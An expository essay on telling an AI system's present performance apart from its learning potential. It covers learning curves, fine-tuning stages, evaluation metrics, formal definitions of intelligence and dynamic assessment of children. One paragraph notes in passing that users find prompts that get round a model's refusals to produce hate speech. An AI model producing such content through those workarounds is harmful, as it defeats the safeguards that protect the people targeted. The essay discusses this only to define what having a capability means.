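# Measuring what an AI system can do now and what it could learn: performance, potential and the evidence from fine-tuning

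## Fixed tests, learning curves and fine-tuning

Most tests of artificial intelligence (AI) systems measure performance, which is how well a system does a set of tasks now. Researchers can also try to measure potential, which is how well, how fast or how reliably a system learns to do the tasks given a stated amount of practice. The two kinds of measurement can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Suppose a laboratory scores two systems, A and B, before any practice, after 100 practice examples and after 1,000.

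| System | No practice | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 72% | 74% |
| B | 50% | 68% | 85% |

A fixed test is a set of tasks on which the laboratory scores each system once, with no opportunity to learn. On the fixed test, A beats B by 20 points. After 100 examples, B has gained 18 points and A has gained 2, so A still leads by 4. After 1,000 examples, B leads by 11. A buyer who can collect only 100 examples should therefore choose A, even though B is improving faster.

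The claim "B has more potential than A" is therefore incomplete. If potential means the score a system reaches, the claim is true at 1,000 examples and false at 100. If it means points gained, the claim is true at both, though B also started with more room to improve. A claim about potential has to state the learning budget, which is the amount of practice allowed, and should also state how potential is measured.

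### Learning curves

A plot of such scores against the number of examples is a learning curve. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines it for machine learning as the expected error on new data after training on n examples. The definition uses expected error because any one set of 100 examples may be unusually helpful, so researchers draw several sets of each size and average the results. Hermann Ebbinghaus applied the idea to human memory in 1885, when he charted how many repetitions a person needed to memorize lists of meaningless syllables. His subject only had to recite the same syllables, whereas a machine learner has to succeed on cases that were not in its training.

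Curves cross in practice too. The evidence Viering and Loog find most convincing is Perlich and colleagues' comparison of two standard methods for sorting cases into classes, logistic regression and decision trees. On 15 of 36 datasets the curves crossed, with logistic regression (the simpler method) ahead on small samples and decision trees ahead on large ones. A single summary number hides such crossings. One popular summary averages the scores over the sample sizes tested, which here gives A 72 and B about 67.7, even though B finishes well ahead.

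It is also unsafe to assume the shape of the rest of a curve. The table places the crossing somewhere between 100 and 1,000 examples, and joining the measured points with straight lines puts it near 340 on an ordinary scale but near 185 on a logarithmic one. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, tested the usual belief that more data always help and that each further example helps less. About 14 per cent of the curves in their database departed significantly from this pattern. Some got worse with more data and never recovered, and some improved abruptly after a flat stretch. The figure does not carry over to language models, because the learners were mostly classical methods working on tables of data and the rate varied widely between them (1.5 per cent for decision trees, 37.7 per cent for linear discriminant analysis). Yan and colleagues also found that crossing curves cause problems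 for a common shortcut in model selection, which is to train every candidate on a little data, drop the worst and continue with the rest. This shortcut would drop B if it were applied to the two invented systems at 100 examples.

### How developers make a language model

For a language model, practice usually means further training. The model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It computes these probabilities using its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

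Pre-training comes first and is by far the longest stage. Developers run a huge and varied body of text through the model and repeatedly adjust its parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account, because the Allen Institute for AI and its partners released the data and the intermediate versions as well as the finished models. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Two shorter stages of about 100 billion tokens each followed, the first rich in mathematics, code and question answering, the second in long documents. The first also included instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for later training. So even a "base" model, the product of pre-training alone,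 may have had some practice at the tasks of the later stages.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses "post-training" for everything after this long first phase. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on examples of inputs with the desired outputs. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) defines SFT as training the model to predict each token from the ones before it, which is the same calculation as in the first phase but with different data. For Olmo 3's reasoning version, the team used about 2.3 million examples, and other models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, had written many of the worked solutions.

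Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own answers to problems, without worked solutions. A program checks the answers, and training makes the correct ones more probable. In mathematics the program compares the answer with the known one; in coding it runs the model's code against a set of tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses a reward of 1 or 0 and subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model. A widely used variant, group relative policy optimization, judges each answer against the others in its group. If the model produces eight answers and two are right, the average reward is 0.25. The right answers score 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so training shifts the parameters towards the right ones. If all eight are wrong, they all score the average and the model learns nothing from them, because RLVR can only reinforce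 a success that has occurred at least once. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this failure as critical for the method.

The Olmo team added direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, between SFT and RLVR. The order of stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models through their training stages. One of them, Apertus 1.5, had reinforcement learning before DPO, and a variant of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT.

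Each stage changes the model's parameters, so a fixed test measures a different system after each one. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 66.2 per cent after SFT, 70.7 after DPO, 72.5 after RLVR and 78.1 after a much longer run of RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues report consistent gains across the three stages, which is fair for mathematics but overstated elsewhere. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the same four versions scored 33.1, 37.0, 31.9 and 30.9.

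### Learning from the prompt

Pre-training, SFT, DPO and RLVR all change the parameters. Another way to give a language model examples is to put them in the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 this way in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. In their "few-shot" condition, the prompt held solved examples, typically between 10 and 100, followed by a new case for the model to complete. The "one-shot" prompt held a single example and the "zero-shot" prompt only an instruction. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 per cent with no examples, 68.0 with one and 71.2 with several. These scores form a learning curve of a sort. Brown and colleagues call plots of such results "in-context learning curves", but stress that no parameters changed.

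*Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) distinguishes examples in the prompt, which change the test case, from training, which changes the model. The examples are gone once the prompt is removed. It is harder to tell whether a model learns a new task from a prompt or only recognizes one from its pre-training, and Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave that question open.

The number of examples no longer cleanly separates prompting from fine-tuning. Brown's team could fit at most a hundred or so into GPT-3's prompt, but *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) cites experiments with hundreds and even thousands. The methods still differ in how much computation extra examples require. Processing a prompt takes computation that grows with the square of its length, so doubling the examples eventually requires about four times as much, compared with twice as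 much for fine-tuning.

### What goes into a learning budget

A learning budget therefore includes computation as well as examples, since a developer can make one pass or eight through the same 1,000 examples and get different models. The computation should include failed attempts, because a result that took four tries used more of it than the successful try alone. Olmo 3's larger model took roughly 47 days of pre-training and 9 of post-training on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Those 9 days covered repeated runs with different settings, because the team had no theory for predicting which would work best.

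The last part is the number of parameters that training may adjust. Full fine-tuning can alter all of them. Methods that need less compute alter a small subset, and *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) names low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as a widely adopted one. LoRA trains two thin grids of numbers, whose product is the change made to a full grid of weights. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, while two thin grids of width 8 have 65,536 numbers in total, or about 0.4 per cent as many. Two models trained on the same 1,000 examples may therefore have had very different chances to learn from them, if training could adjust far more parameters in one than in the other.

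### The measures

Loss and perplexity measure how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually occurred, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Models can be compared fairly only on the same text, and those that divide text into tokens differently need a common unit. For some of their tests, Ettinger and colleagues divide by the number of bytes in the text rather than the number of tokens.

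A few-shot score is a model's test score when its prompt includes a few solved examples and its parameters are unchanged. If the prompt contains five solved questions and the model then answers 130 of 200 new ones correctly, its five-shot score is 65 per cent.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly k answers would give a noisy figure, so Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

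pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that a random k of the n answers are all wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 0.78. The average over all problems is the model's score. Some care is needed where luck can produce a right answer: on multiple-choice questions with four options, blind guessing has a pass@8 of about 90 per cent.

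The other two measures assess predictions. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 for reversed orderings to 1 for identical ones. If a predictor ranks five models correctly except that it swaps the top two, the correlation is 0.9. R squared is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictor explains, so it depends on the size of the differences as well as their order. Suppose three models end up at 60, 70 and 80 per cent and the forecasts were 65, 70 and 75. The squared errors add up to 50. Guessing the average, 70, for every model would have given 200, so R squared is 1 − 50/200, or 0.75. The rank correlation in this example is perfect, which is enough for a developer to pick the best candidate but not to say how good it will be.

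### Two questions

The first question is whether to measure potential at all. A fixed test is easy to repeat and describes the system people would use today, while a measure of potential depends on a budget that someone has to choose. But some researchers define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, which a fixed test does not measure.

The second question is what fine-tuning can tell us about potential. When a fine-tuned model succeeds at a task that the earlier version failed, the training may have added the ability, or it may have brought out a latent capability, one that the parameters already supported but ordinary prompting did not reveal. Developers also have to choose which model to fine-tune. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* that fine-tuning every candidate is prohibitively expensive,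 so it would help to know whether perplexity or a few-shot score, both available beforehand, can identify the model that will do best.

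## Performance and potential as two different things to measure

A model that fails a test may still be able to do the task, either because it has the ability but didn't show it, or because it lacks the ability but could acquire it. Aristotle separated these two senses of being able in the fourth century BC, in book II, chapter 5 of *De Anima* ("On the Soul"). His example is knowledge of grammar, which for the Greeks included reading and writing. Someone who has never studied grammar can know it in the sense that human beings can learn such things. Someone who has studied it can use it at will, unless something external prevents them. Aristotle contrasts both with a person who is using the knowledge now to recognize a particular letter A.

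A person who was never taught to read has to change through instruction before they can read, whereas a literate person needs only an occasion. A model's latent capability is like the literate person's unused knowledge, because the model needs only the right prompt. Its learning potential is like the untaught person's capacity to learn, because its parameters have to change first. The comparison is loose in that a literate person can start reading at will, while a model depends on a user to find the right prompt, which may take a long search.

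Suppose a model answers 40 per cent of a set of questions with an ordinary prompt, 65 per cent with the best prompt anyone has found, and 80 per cent after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Its performance is its expected score with its present parameters under stated conditions, here 40 per cent with the ordinary prompt. Its latent capability is the best score the same parameters would support under any permitted conditions. This is at least 65 per cent, and could be higher because nobody can try every prompt. Its learning potential is its expected score after a stated learning budget, here 80 per cent after 1,000 examples. Better prompting alone accounts for 25 of the 40 points between the first and last scores. The other 15 may reflect new capability, or an untried prompt might have produced them without fine-tuning.

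### Universal intelligence

A well-known formal definition of machine intelligence falls between performance and learning potential. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to any agent, whether human, animal or machine. In their framework an agent acts, the environment responds with an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent's universal intelligence is

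Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent, defined as the rule by which it chooses each action given everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ over an unending interaction. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a chosen reference computer. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with an 11-bit program has half that, so success in simple environments counts most.

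An environment can involve chance and still meet the requirement that a computer could simulate it. *Universal Intelligence* points out that although a sequence of coin flips is not computable, the probabilities behind it are, and the definition requires only that those be computable.

An agent that learns and an agent that never does can have the same value V in an environment. Suppose an environment has two buttons, one of which pays 1/2 if pressed on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, while the other pays nothing. The left button pays in one version of the environment, and the right button pays in another, equally complex version. One agent presses left first and switches if it receives nothing. Another tosses a coin before every press to choose a button. Where the right button pays, the first agent learns from one mistake, missing the first 1/2 but collecting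 everything after it, for a total of 1/2. The coin-tossing agent never learns, but its expected total is also 1/2.

Over both versions, the switching agent averages 3/4 and the coin-tossing agent 1/2, so learning raises the overall score. Fast learning raises it more, because rewards that add up to a finite total must eventually become small. But the formula has no separate term for learning. Formally, π is one fixed rule, so Υ measures performance, even though part of what the rule does is learn from its history. François Chollet later defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, which makes learning central to the definition.

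Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester cannot assume that a machine, any more than an animal, will understand instructions. They acknowledge that this confounds solving a task with finding out what the task is. The switching agent's first mistake is an example, since the agent had no way to know which button gave the reward.

Υ also cannot serve as a test as it stands. No program can compute K for every environment, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, describe the proposal as a definition that would need infinite time in each of infinitely many environments. They had earlier designed a more practical test in *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010), in which the difficulty and speed of the environments adapt to the subject. In a trial of a simplified prototype, humans and AI agents did the same exercises through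 different interfaces, and the humans did not perform clearly better. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo took this as a sign that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. The inference is reasonable given how limited the exercises were, but it assumes in advance that the humans should have performed better.

### Potential as speed and likelihood

In *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013) treat potential as a quantity in its own right. People usually judge animals, including other people, by what they could become, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe see no reason to treat machines differently. They use "potential ability" to mean how quickly a system attains an ability and how likely it is to do so. Both depend on the system's surroundings, because education or environment can speed up an animal's development or spoil it.

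The system more likely to reach a pass mark may also be the slower one to reach it. Suppose developers train system C ten times, and in nine of the runs it reaches the mark after between 600 and 1,000 examples. System D reaches the mark in only three runs out of ten, but always within 200 examples. One measure that combines speed and probability is the share of runs that reach the mark within a set number of training examples. At 200 examples, D scores 30 per cent and C scores zero. At 1,000 examples, C scores 90 per cent and D still scores 30. This measure differs from the average score after training, which could be high for a system that always comes close to the mark but never reaches it.

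Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also distinguish permanent from temporal potentials. An earlier version of the work, *Potential Properties of Turing Machines* (2012), calls temporal potentials "transitory". This distinction matters particularly for trained models, which can gain an ability in one round of training and lose it in the next.

A long test can train its subject, which makes present ability harder to measure. Legg and Hutter want a test to be repeatable, so that a subject who retakes it soon afterwards does not do much better. They also note that longer tests help reduce chance variation. These two aims conflict when the subject learns from the questions. If it scores 50 per cent at the start of a long test and 90 per cent at the end, its average of about 70 describes neither its initial ability nor what it can learn. Testers of language models can usually avoid this problem by starting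 each question with the same parameters and an empty prompt, but not when the task itself is a long interaction, as in Legg and Hutter's environments.

### The universal-machine problem

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop would qualify if its memory could grow without limit. Universal machines complicate the idea of potential. *Cognitive Development and Potential* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017) asks whether such a machine could acquire any ability with the right education, if speed did not matter.

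1. Any agent that a computer can run is a program, which takes the history so far and returns the next action.
2. A universal machine can run any program. So for every such agent there is an input, namely the agent's own program, after which the machine behaves exactly as the agent would.
3. A system has the potential for an ability if there is some input after which it has the ability.
4. A universal machine therefore has the potential for every ability that any program has.
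5. All universal machines therefore have the same potential, and a measure of potential cannot rank them.

The conclusion is hard to accept because it gives a laptop whose only software is a program interpreter the same potential as a system that learns French from a few hundred sentences. It would also apply to people, since Hernández-Orallo regards humans as universal machines in a way. The facts about computation are standard, so the weak point is the definition of potential, which requires only that a suitable input exist. It sets no limit on the input's length, the machine's running time or how unlikely it is that anyone would supply the input.

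A limit on experience rules out many of the inputs. A machine limited to 1,000 examples of 1,000 bits each receives a million bits, too few for a one-megabyte program, which has 8 million. The limit also makes the differences between universal machines matter, because a program that is short in one machine's language may be long in another's. The extra length is never more than the length of a translator between the languages, which doesn't matter if experience is unlimited but could use up a small limit.

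A time limit excludes machines that could imitate the right agent only very slowly. If a task requires an answer within a second, a machine that needs an hour to imitate each step does not have the ability in any useful sense.

The remaining limit is on how likely the input is, and this limit best separates learning from programming. A random string of bits has a 1 in 2^100 chance (about 8 in 10^31) of beginning with one particular 100-bit program. A system that learns French from ordinary sentences needs nothing so improbable. This answer works only if someone specifies which experiences are likely, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that potential depends on the distribution of environments. It seems right to say that the bare laptop has a great deal of potential on a programmer's desk, where finished programs arrive every day, as long as we specify that environment.

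### Competence without performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence and performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when prompted to express that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", so the error is in performance. Someone who speaks only English can't follow a conversation in Mandarin because they lack competence in the language. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

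People can know far more than they are able to express. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo cite Kate Allatt, who developed locked-in syndrome. Her doctors and family could have learned nothing from a spoken test, and people thought she was in a vegetative state until they realized she could spell out words by blinking. Firestone's examples include infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. In experiments that do not depend on motor control, however, infants stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface.

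Firestone argues that comparisons between humans and machines need the same care, and that testers can give machines human limits, give humans machine limits, or fit the task to each. In one of his examples, image-recognition networks confidently label visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on that list, people agreed with the networks more often than chance. In another example, human accuracy dropped suddenly when a fragment of a picture shrank below a critical size, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually. But the experimenters had picked the fragments by testing humans. When Funke and colleagues picked fragments by testing the networks instead, the networks showed the same sudden drop.

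Another of Firestone's examples is less convincing as evidence of competence. Many networks label a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, because they rely on texture where people rely on shape. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose texture gave no clue to the object, and these networks relied on shape. Firestone concludes that such networks could have used shape but did not until their environment required it. That is a fair claim about a type of network, but the networks that relied on shape had different parameters from the ones that labelled the cat an elephant. The experiment shows that the design can learn to use shape, which is learning potential, but it does not show whether the original networks already had that ability.

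### What it is for a model to have a capability

Knowledge inside a network is hard to observe directly. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition that testers can apply to behaviour. A model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries" to do the task. The conditions include the prompt and the method of sampling answers. A model "tries" to do a task, in this technical sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. This does not imply that the model has intentions.

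Their behavioural test for this is that the output should change when a relevant part of the question changes and stay the same when an irrelevant part does. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should give a different answer if 24 replaces 23, and the same answer if the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". If the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, its answer to the original question is right, but it will still answer 57 when the first number is 24, so it was not adding.

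Without this clause, a model would count as capable of anything it reliably got right under some conditions, including by memorizing the answers or copying them from the prompt. Shortcuts cause similar errors in practice. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues traced much of this success to three simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT's accuracy fell on examples they built so that the rules would give wrong answers.

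Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure. Testers run many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail the behavioural test, and score the rest. The model has the capability if it succeeds reliably under any one set of conditions. To compare two models fairly, Harding and Sharadin would test each under the conditions that suit it best, since the same prompt may handicap one model more than the other.

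There should be a limit to this generosity, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose that an interface should neither add nor hide information about the task. That rule is hard to apply to solved examples in a prompt. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the examples get the model to attempt the right task, but they may also contain information about how to do it. A score that rises when examples are added to the prompt is therefore weaker evidence of a latent capability than a score that rises when the question is reworded.

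Harding and Sharadin also argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, mostly changes how often the model attempts a task, not how well it succeeds when it does. A model that has learned to refuse requests for hate speech can usually still produce it, as users show when they find prompts that get round the refusals. They admit that their account has difficulty with a case where training worked so well that no prompt could ever elicit hate speech. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest also requiring that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, meaning that it has a reasonable probability of taking that action.

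### Three test cases

A model can fail a test only because of how it formats its answers. Suppose a geography test asks for the letter of the correct option, and a model writes "Paris" instead of "B". A strict scoring program gives it zero. Harding and Sharadin would count the ability as present, since a clearer prompt or a more tolerant program would reveal it. They cite GPT-4, which seemed to get worse at coding between updates because it had started formatting its code differently. A careless measure of potential, by contrast, can overstate what a model has learned. If ten examples teach the model to answer with letters, its score might jump from 0 to 90 per cent, and it would appear to have learned geography very quickly. Testers can check by rescoring the original answers with a program that accepts city names. If that score is also 90 per cent, the examples taught the model only the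 format.

Before training, a network's parameters are random numbers, so it can get an answer right only by luck. Harding and Sharadin use an imaginary model that picks every token at random to show why such successes do not count. Unlike that model's output, an untrained network's output can depend on the question. But rewording the question is as likely to change the output as altering the question's meaning, so the output fails their test. The procedure then discards every output and leaves nothing to score, so the conditional definition is neither confirmed nor refuted. The network does fail the requirement of an available action, because it has almost no chance of producing correct answers across a range of questions.

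An untrained network's learning potential depends entirely on the budget. After 1,000 examples, the network will probably still be nearly useless at answering questions in English. After trillions of tokens, it may be a capable language model, since every such model began as an untrained network. With no limit, a developer could set each parameter to its value in the best model of the same design. Every untrained network of that design would then have the same potential, which is the universal-machine problem again.

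Firestone describes a study in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine stayed at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. If a later network succeeded after a million examples, that would show it had the potential to learn the task given a million examples, but not whether it could learn it from six.

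It is harder to tell whether such a success would show that the ability was there beforehand. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they accept success after very little computation, relative to the original training, as indirect evidence that the earlier model already had the ability. For language models, this comparison can mislead. A million examples of 500 tokens each come to 500 million tokens, less than one ten-thousandth of the 5.5 trillion in the main pre-training of the larger Olmo 3 model. Yet a million sentence pairs could contain the entire vocabulary and grammar of a language invented after pre-training ended. A model that learned to translate that language would have gained, with relatively little computation, an ability it could not have had before.

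## What learning tests add when people are tested

Psychologists have spent decades comparing tests of present skill with tests of learning, mostly in schools. They have generally found that a learning test predicts later achievement about as well as a test of present skill, and that the two together predict it slightly better than the skill test alone. They also found a statistical problem with measuring improvement, which affects tests of AI systems too.

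### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into two kinds. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence is the ability to use what one has already learned. A vocabulary question depends on crystallized intelligence, because nobody can work out the meaning of "ennui" by reasoning. Solving a puzzle that shows a triangle turning upside down and asks for the same change to an arrow takes hardly any schooling. In Cattell's account, people build up crystallized intelligence by applying their fluid intelligence to lessons and experience, so two people who reason equally well can end up knowing very different amounts.

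Frey and Niileksela (2026), in *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement*, suggest that the distinction can help teachers tell whether a pupil is weak at mathematics because of difficulty with reasoning or gaps in what the pupil was taught.

Cattell's distinction, which François Chollet later used in his account of machine intelligence, differs from the one between performance and potential. A test of fluid intelligence is usually still a fixed test, so testers have to infer how much a person would gain from a lesson.

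### The zone of proximal development

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky proposed in the 1930s that testers should also measure what a child can do with help. In his best-known example, two ten-year-olds can each solve problems meant for eight-year-olds on their own. With some guidance from an adult, one manages problems meant for twelve-year-olds and the other only those meant for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky called the gap between unaided and guided performance the zone of proximal development. It is four years wide for the first child and one year for the second, although an ordinary test would give them the same score.

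Vygotsky expected that children would later be able to do alone what they can now do with help. If he was right, children's scores when they are given help should improve predictions of their later achievement.

A child's score on a guided test can mix latent capability with learning potential unless the tester records whether the child needed only a prompt, such as "Look at the question again", or a full demonstration.

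### Dynamic assessment

Dynamic assessment builds Vygotsky's idea into a test. Psychologists call ordinary tests "static" because the examiner gives no feedback. Dixon, Oxley and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic assessment as a predictor of reading development*, describe two main formats. In one, the examiner tests the child, teaches briefly and tests again, then scores the gain or the final level. In the other, called graduated prompts, the examiner gives a more explicit hint after each mistake and bases the score on how much help the child needed.

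Tests for young readers often use invented words, so that no child has seen them before. In one test the examiner teaches children to read "vop", "vope" and "vopping", which follow three different spelling rules. A child has to read five out of six new words correctly before moving on to the next rule, and a child who fails gets a more explicit lesson. Other versions use unfamiliar symbols, such as Hebrew letters or strings of dots and dashes.

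### Do these tests improve predictions?

Researchers usually judge a learning test by how much more of the variation in later achievement it explains when added to an ordinary test. Suppose each test has a correlation of 0.6 with reading a year later, and the two tests have the same correlation with each other. (Correlations of roughly this size are common for early reading tests.) The ordinary test alone explains 0.6 squared, or 36 per cent, of the variation in later reading, and both together explain 45 per cent. The learning test would also explain 36 per cent by itself, but it adds only 9 percentage points because the ordinary test already captures much of what it measures.

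Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs reviewed 24 studies of this kind in 2008, covering many school subjects. As Dixon and colleagues summarize it, dynamic and static scores had similar correlations with later achievement, but the dynamic scores explained additional variation in mathematics, reading, writing and other outcomes. Dixon's team then reviewed 18 studies of reading, with a median of 120 participants. Where the researchers had controlled for several static measures, the dynamic test typically added about 5 per cent. The ranges were wide:

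| What the test taught | Later outcome | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing the sounds within words | Accuracy of word reading | 4–21% |
| Hearing the sounds within words | Speed of reading | 1–9% |
| Turning letters or symbols into sounds | Accuracy of word reading | 1–17% |
| Turning letters or symbols into sounds | Speed of reading | 4–8% |
| Turning letters or symbols into sounds | Reading comprehension | 1% |
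| Using the parts and grammar of words | Reading comprehension | 4–33.4% |

The largest figures are the least reliable. The 33.4 per cent comes from a study of 50 teenage girls learning English in Iran, which controlled only for a static test of the same skill. A study of 813 Chilean pupils found 4 to 5 per cent after controlling for earlier reading comprehension, but this was no longer statistically significant once the researchers added a test of nonverbal reasoning. The 1 per cent comes from a study of 318 American first-graders, and it remained after controls for vocabulary, IQ, attention and several reading skills. The review covered only peer-reviewed work, so it may also have missed studies that found nothing.

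The advantage can fade with time. Gellert and Elbro gave 160 Danish children both kinds of test in kindergarten. The dynamic score added 7 per cent to the prediction of word reading at the end of that year and 3 per cent the following November, but its contribution was no longer significant by the end of first grade. The advantage lasted longer in another Danish study, in which Poulsen and Elbro taught children the invented names of three cartoon animals before formal reading lessons began. The share of names recalled correctly still added 6 per cent to the prediction of how well the children read invented words in fifth grade.

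A tester can also measure learning by following ordinary progress at school. Caffrey (2006), in *A comparison of dynamic assessment and progress monitoring*, gave 120 kindergarten and first-grade pupils a dynamic test in the autumn and then tested their reading every week. Among the first-graders, the dynamic score, the starting level and the rate of progress over five weeks each explained some variation in spring reading that the other two did not. In the much smaller kindergarten group, the starting level explained the most variation on all four spring tests. Present performance therefore remained a valuable predictor alongside the two measures of learning.

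### Which pupils benefit

Learning tests seem most useful where ordinary tests cannot tell pupils apart. Before children learn to read, most score near zero on a reading test, which psychologists call a floor effect. In a German study of 243 children, a dynamic test improved the prediction of reading speed only among those who could not yet read. *Dynamic Assessment of Reading Difficulties* reports that Lidz and colleagues also found better predictions of reading from dynamic testing among students with disabilities. *Does dynamic assessment offer an alternative approach*, a companion review of 14 articles by Dixon's team, found that a single dynamic test sometimes worked well for identifying children who would later have a reading disorder, and that adding static tests improved the results somewhat.

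Supporters have long hoped that learning tests would be fairer to children who have had fewer chances to learn. The National Center on Improving Literacy warns in *Dynamic Assessment* (2025) that static tests may wrongly flag students from varied backgrounds as at risk. It cites Petersen, Gragg and Spencer, who reported that dynamic assessment reduced bias in predictions six years ahead. The argument for fairness is plausible, but it still needs a comparison of how well the tests predict for bilingual and monolingual children, which none of the 18 studies that Dixon and colleagues reviewed set out to make.

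### A randomized comparison

In most of this research, every child takes both tests. *Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions* (Büchli, Beckmann and Troche, 2026) instead randomly assigned 279 Swiss fifth- and sixth-graders to one of three versions of the same 16 visual puzzles. One group got no feedback. The other two worked through extra puzzles after a mistake, with up to four levels of help: an invitation to try again, a video about the specific error, a video explaining all the rules, and finally the answer. One of these groups got the feedback from a tablet, and the other got equivalent explanations from a trained instructor sitting beside the child.

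Two weeks later everyone took the puzzles without feedback. Compared with the group that had received no feedback, the tablet group scored 0.36 standard deviations higher and the instructor's group 0.84 higher. The teaching had worked, but the learning scores were no more closely related to school grades than the ordinary scores were, and in this sample the relationship was slightly weaker.

This result is limited evidence because the grades came from the previous school year. The study therefore did not test whether learning scores predict future achievement, which is where a measure of potential should have its advantage. The learning test was also less reliable than the ordinary one (0.65 against 0.78), and that difference alone would reduce a correlation of 0.50 to about 0.46. When Büchli and colleagues left out the pupils with the highest grades, the ordinary test's relationship with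 grades weakened and the tablet version's did not. This fits the idea that learning tests help most with weaker pupils, but the team noticed the pattern only after looking at the data and did not test it formally.

Frey and Niileksela consider it an open question whether knowing how much support a student needs improves predictions of academic success. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018), in *Dynamic assessment*, see the method's main promise in giving teachers information they can use in the classroom, rather than in prediction. Recording which hint led a child to the right answer may be useful even if it doesn't improve predictions.

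### Why gain scores are unreliable

The most obvious measure of learning is the score after teaching minus the score before. Unfortunately, it can be much less reliable than either score. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, as opposed to chance, such as lucky guesses or a bad night's sleep. If both tests have the same variance and their chance errors are independent, then

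reliability of the difference = (mean reliability of the two tests − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation).

If both tests have a reliability of 0.9 and their scores correlate at 0.8, the reliability of the gain is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), or 0.5. If the variance of each test is 1, chance accounts for 0.1 of it, and the variance of the gain is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8, or 0.4. Subtraction removes most of the real differences between people, because those who did well the first time mostly did well again. It does not remove the chance errors, which add up to 0.2. Half of the variation in gains is therefore chance, even though both tests are reliable.

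Gains seem less reliable in the Swiss study. Its ordinary test had a reliability of 0.78 at first and 0.85 two weeks later, though the second figure is for all three groups. For the pupils who got no feedback, scores from the two sittings had a correlation of 0.71. If their scores had equal variances at both sittings, the reliability of their gains would be only about 0.36.

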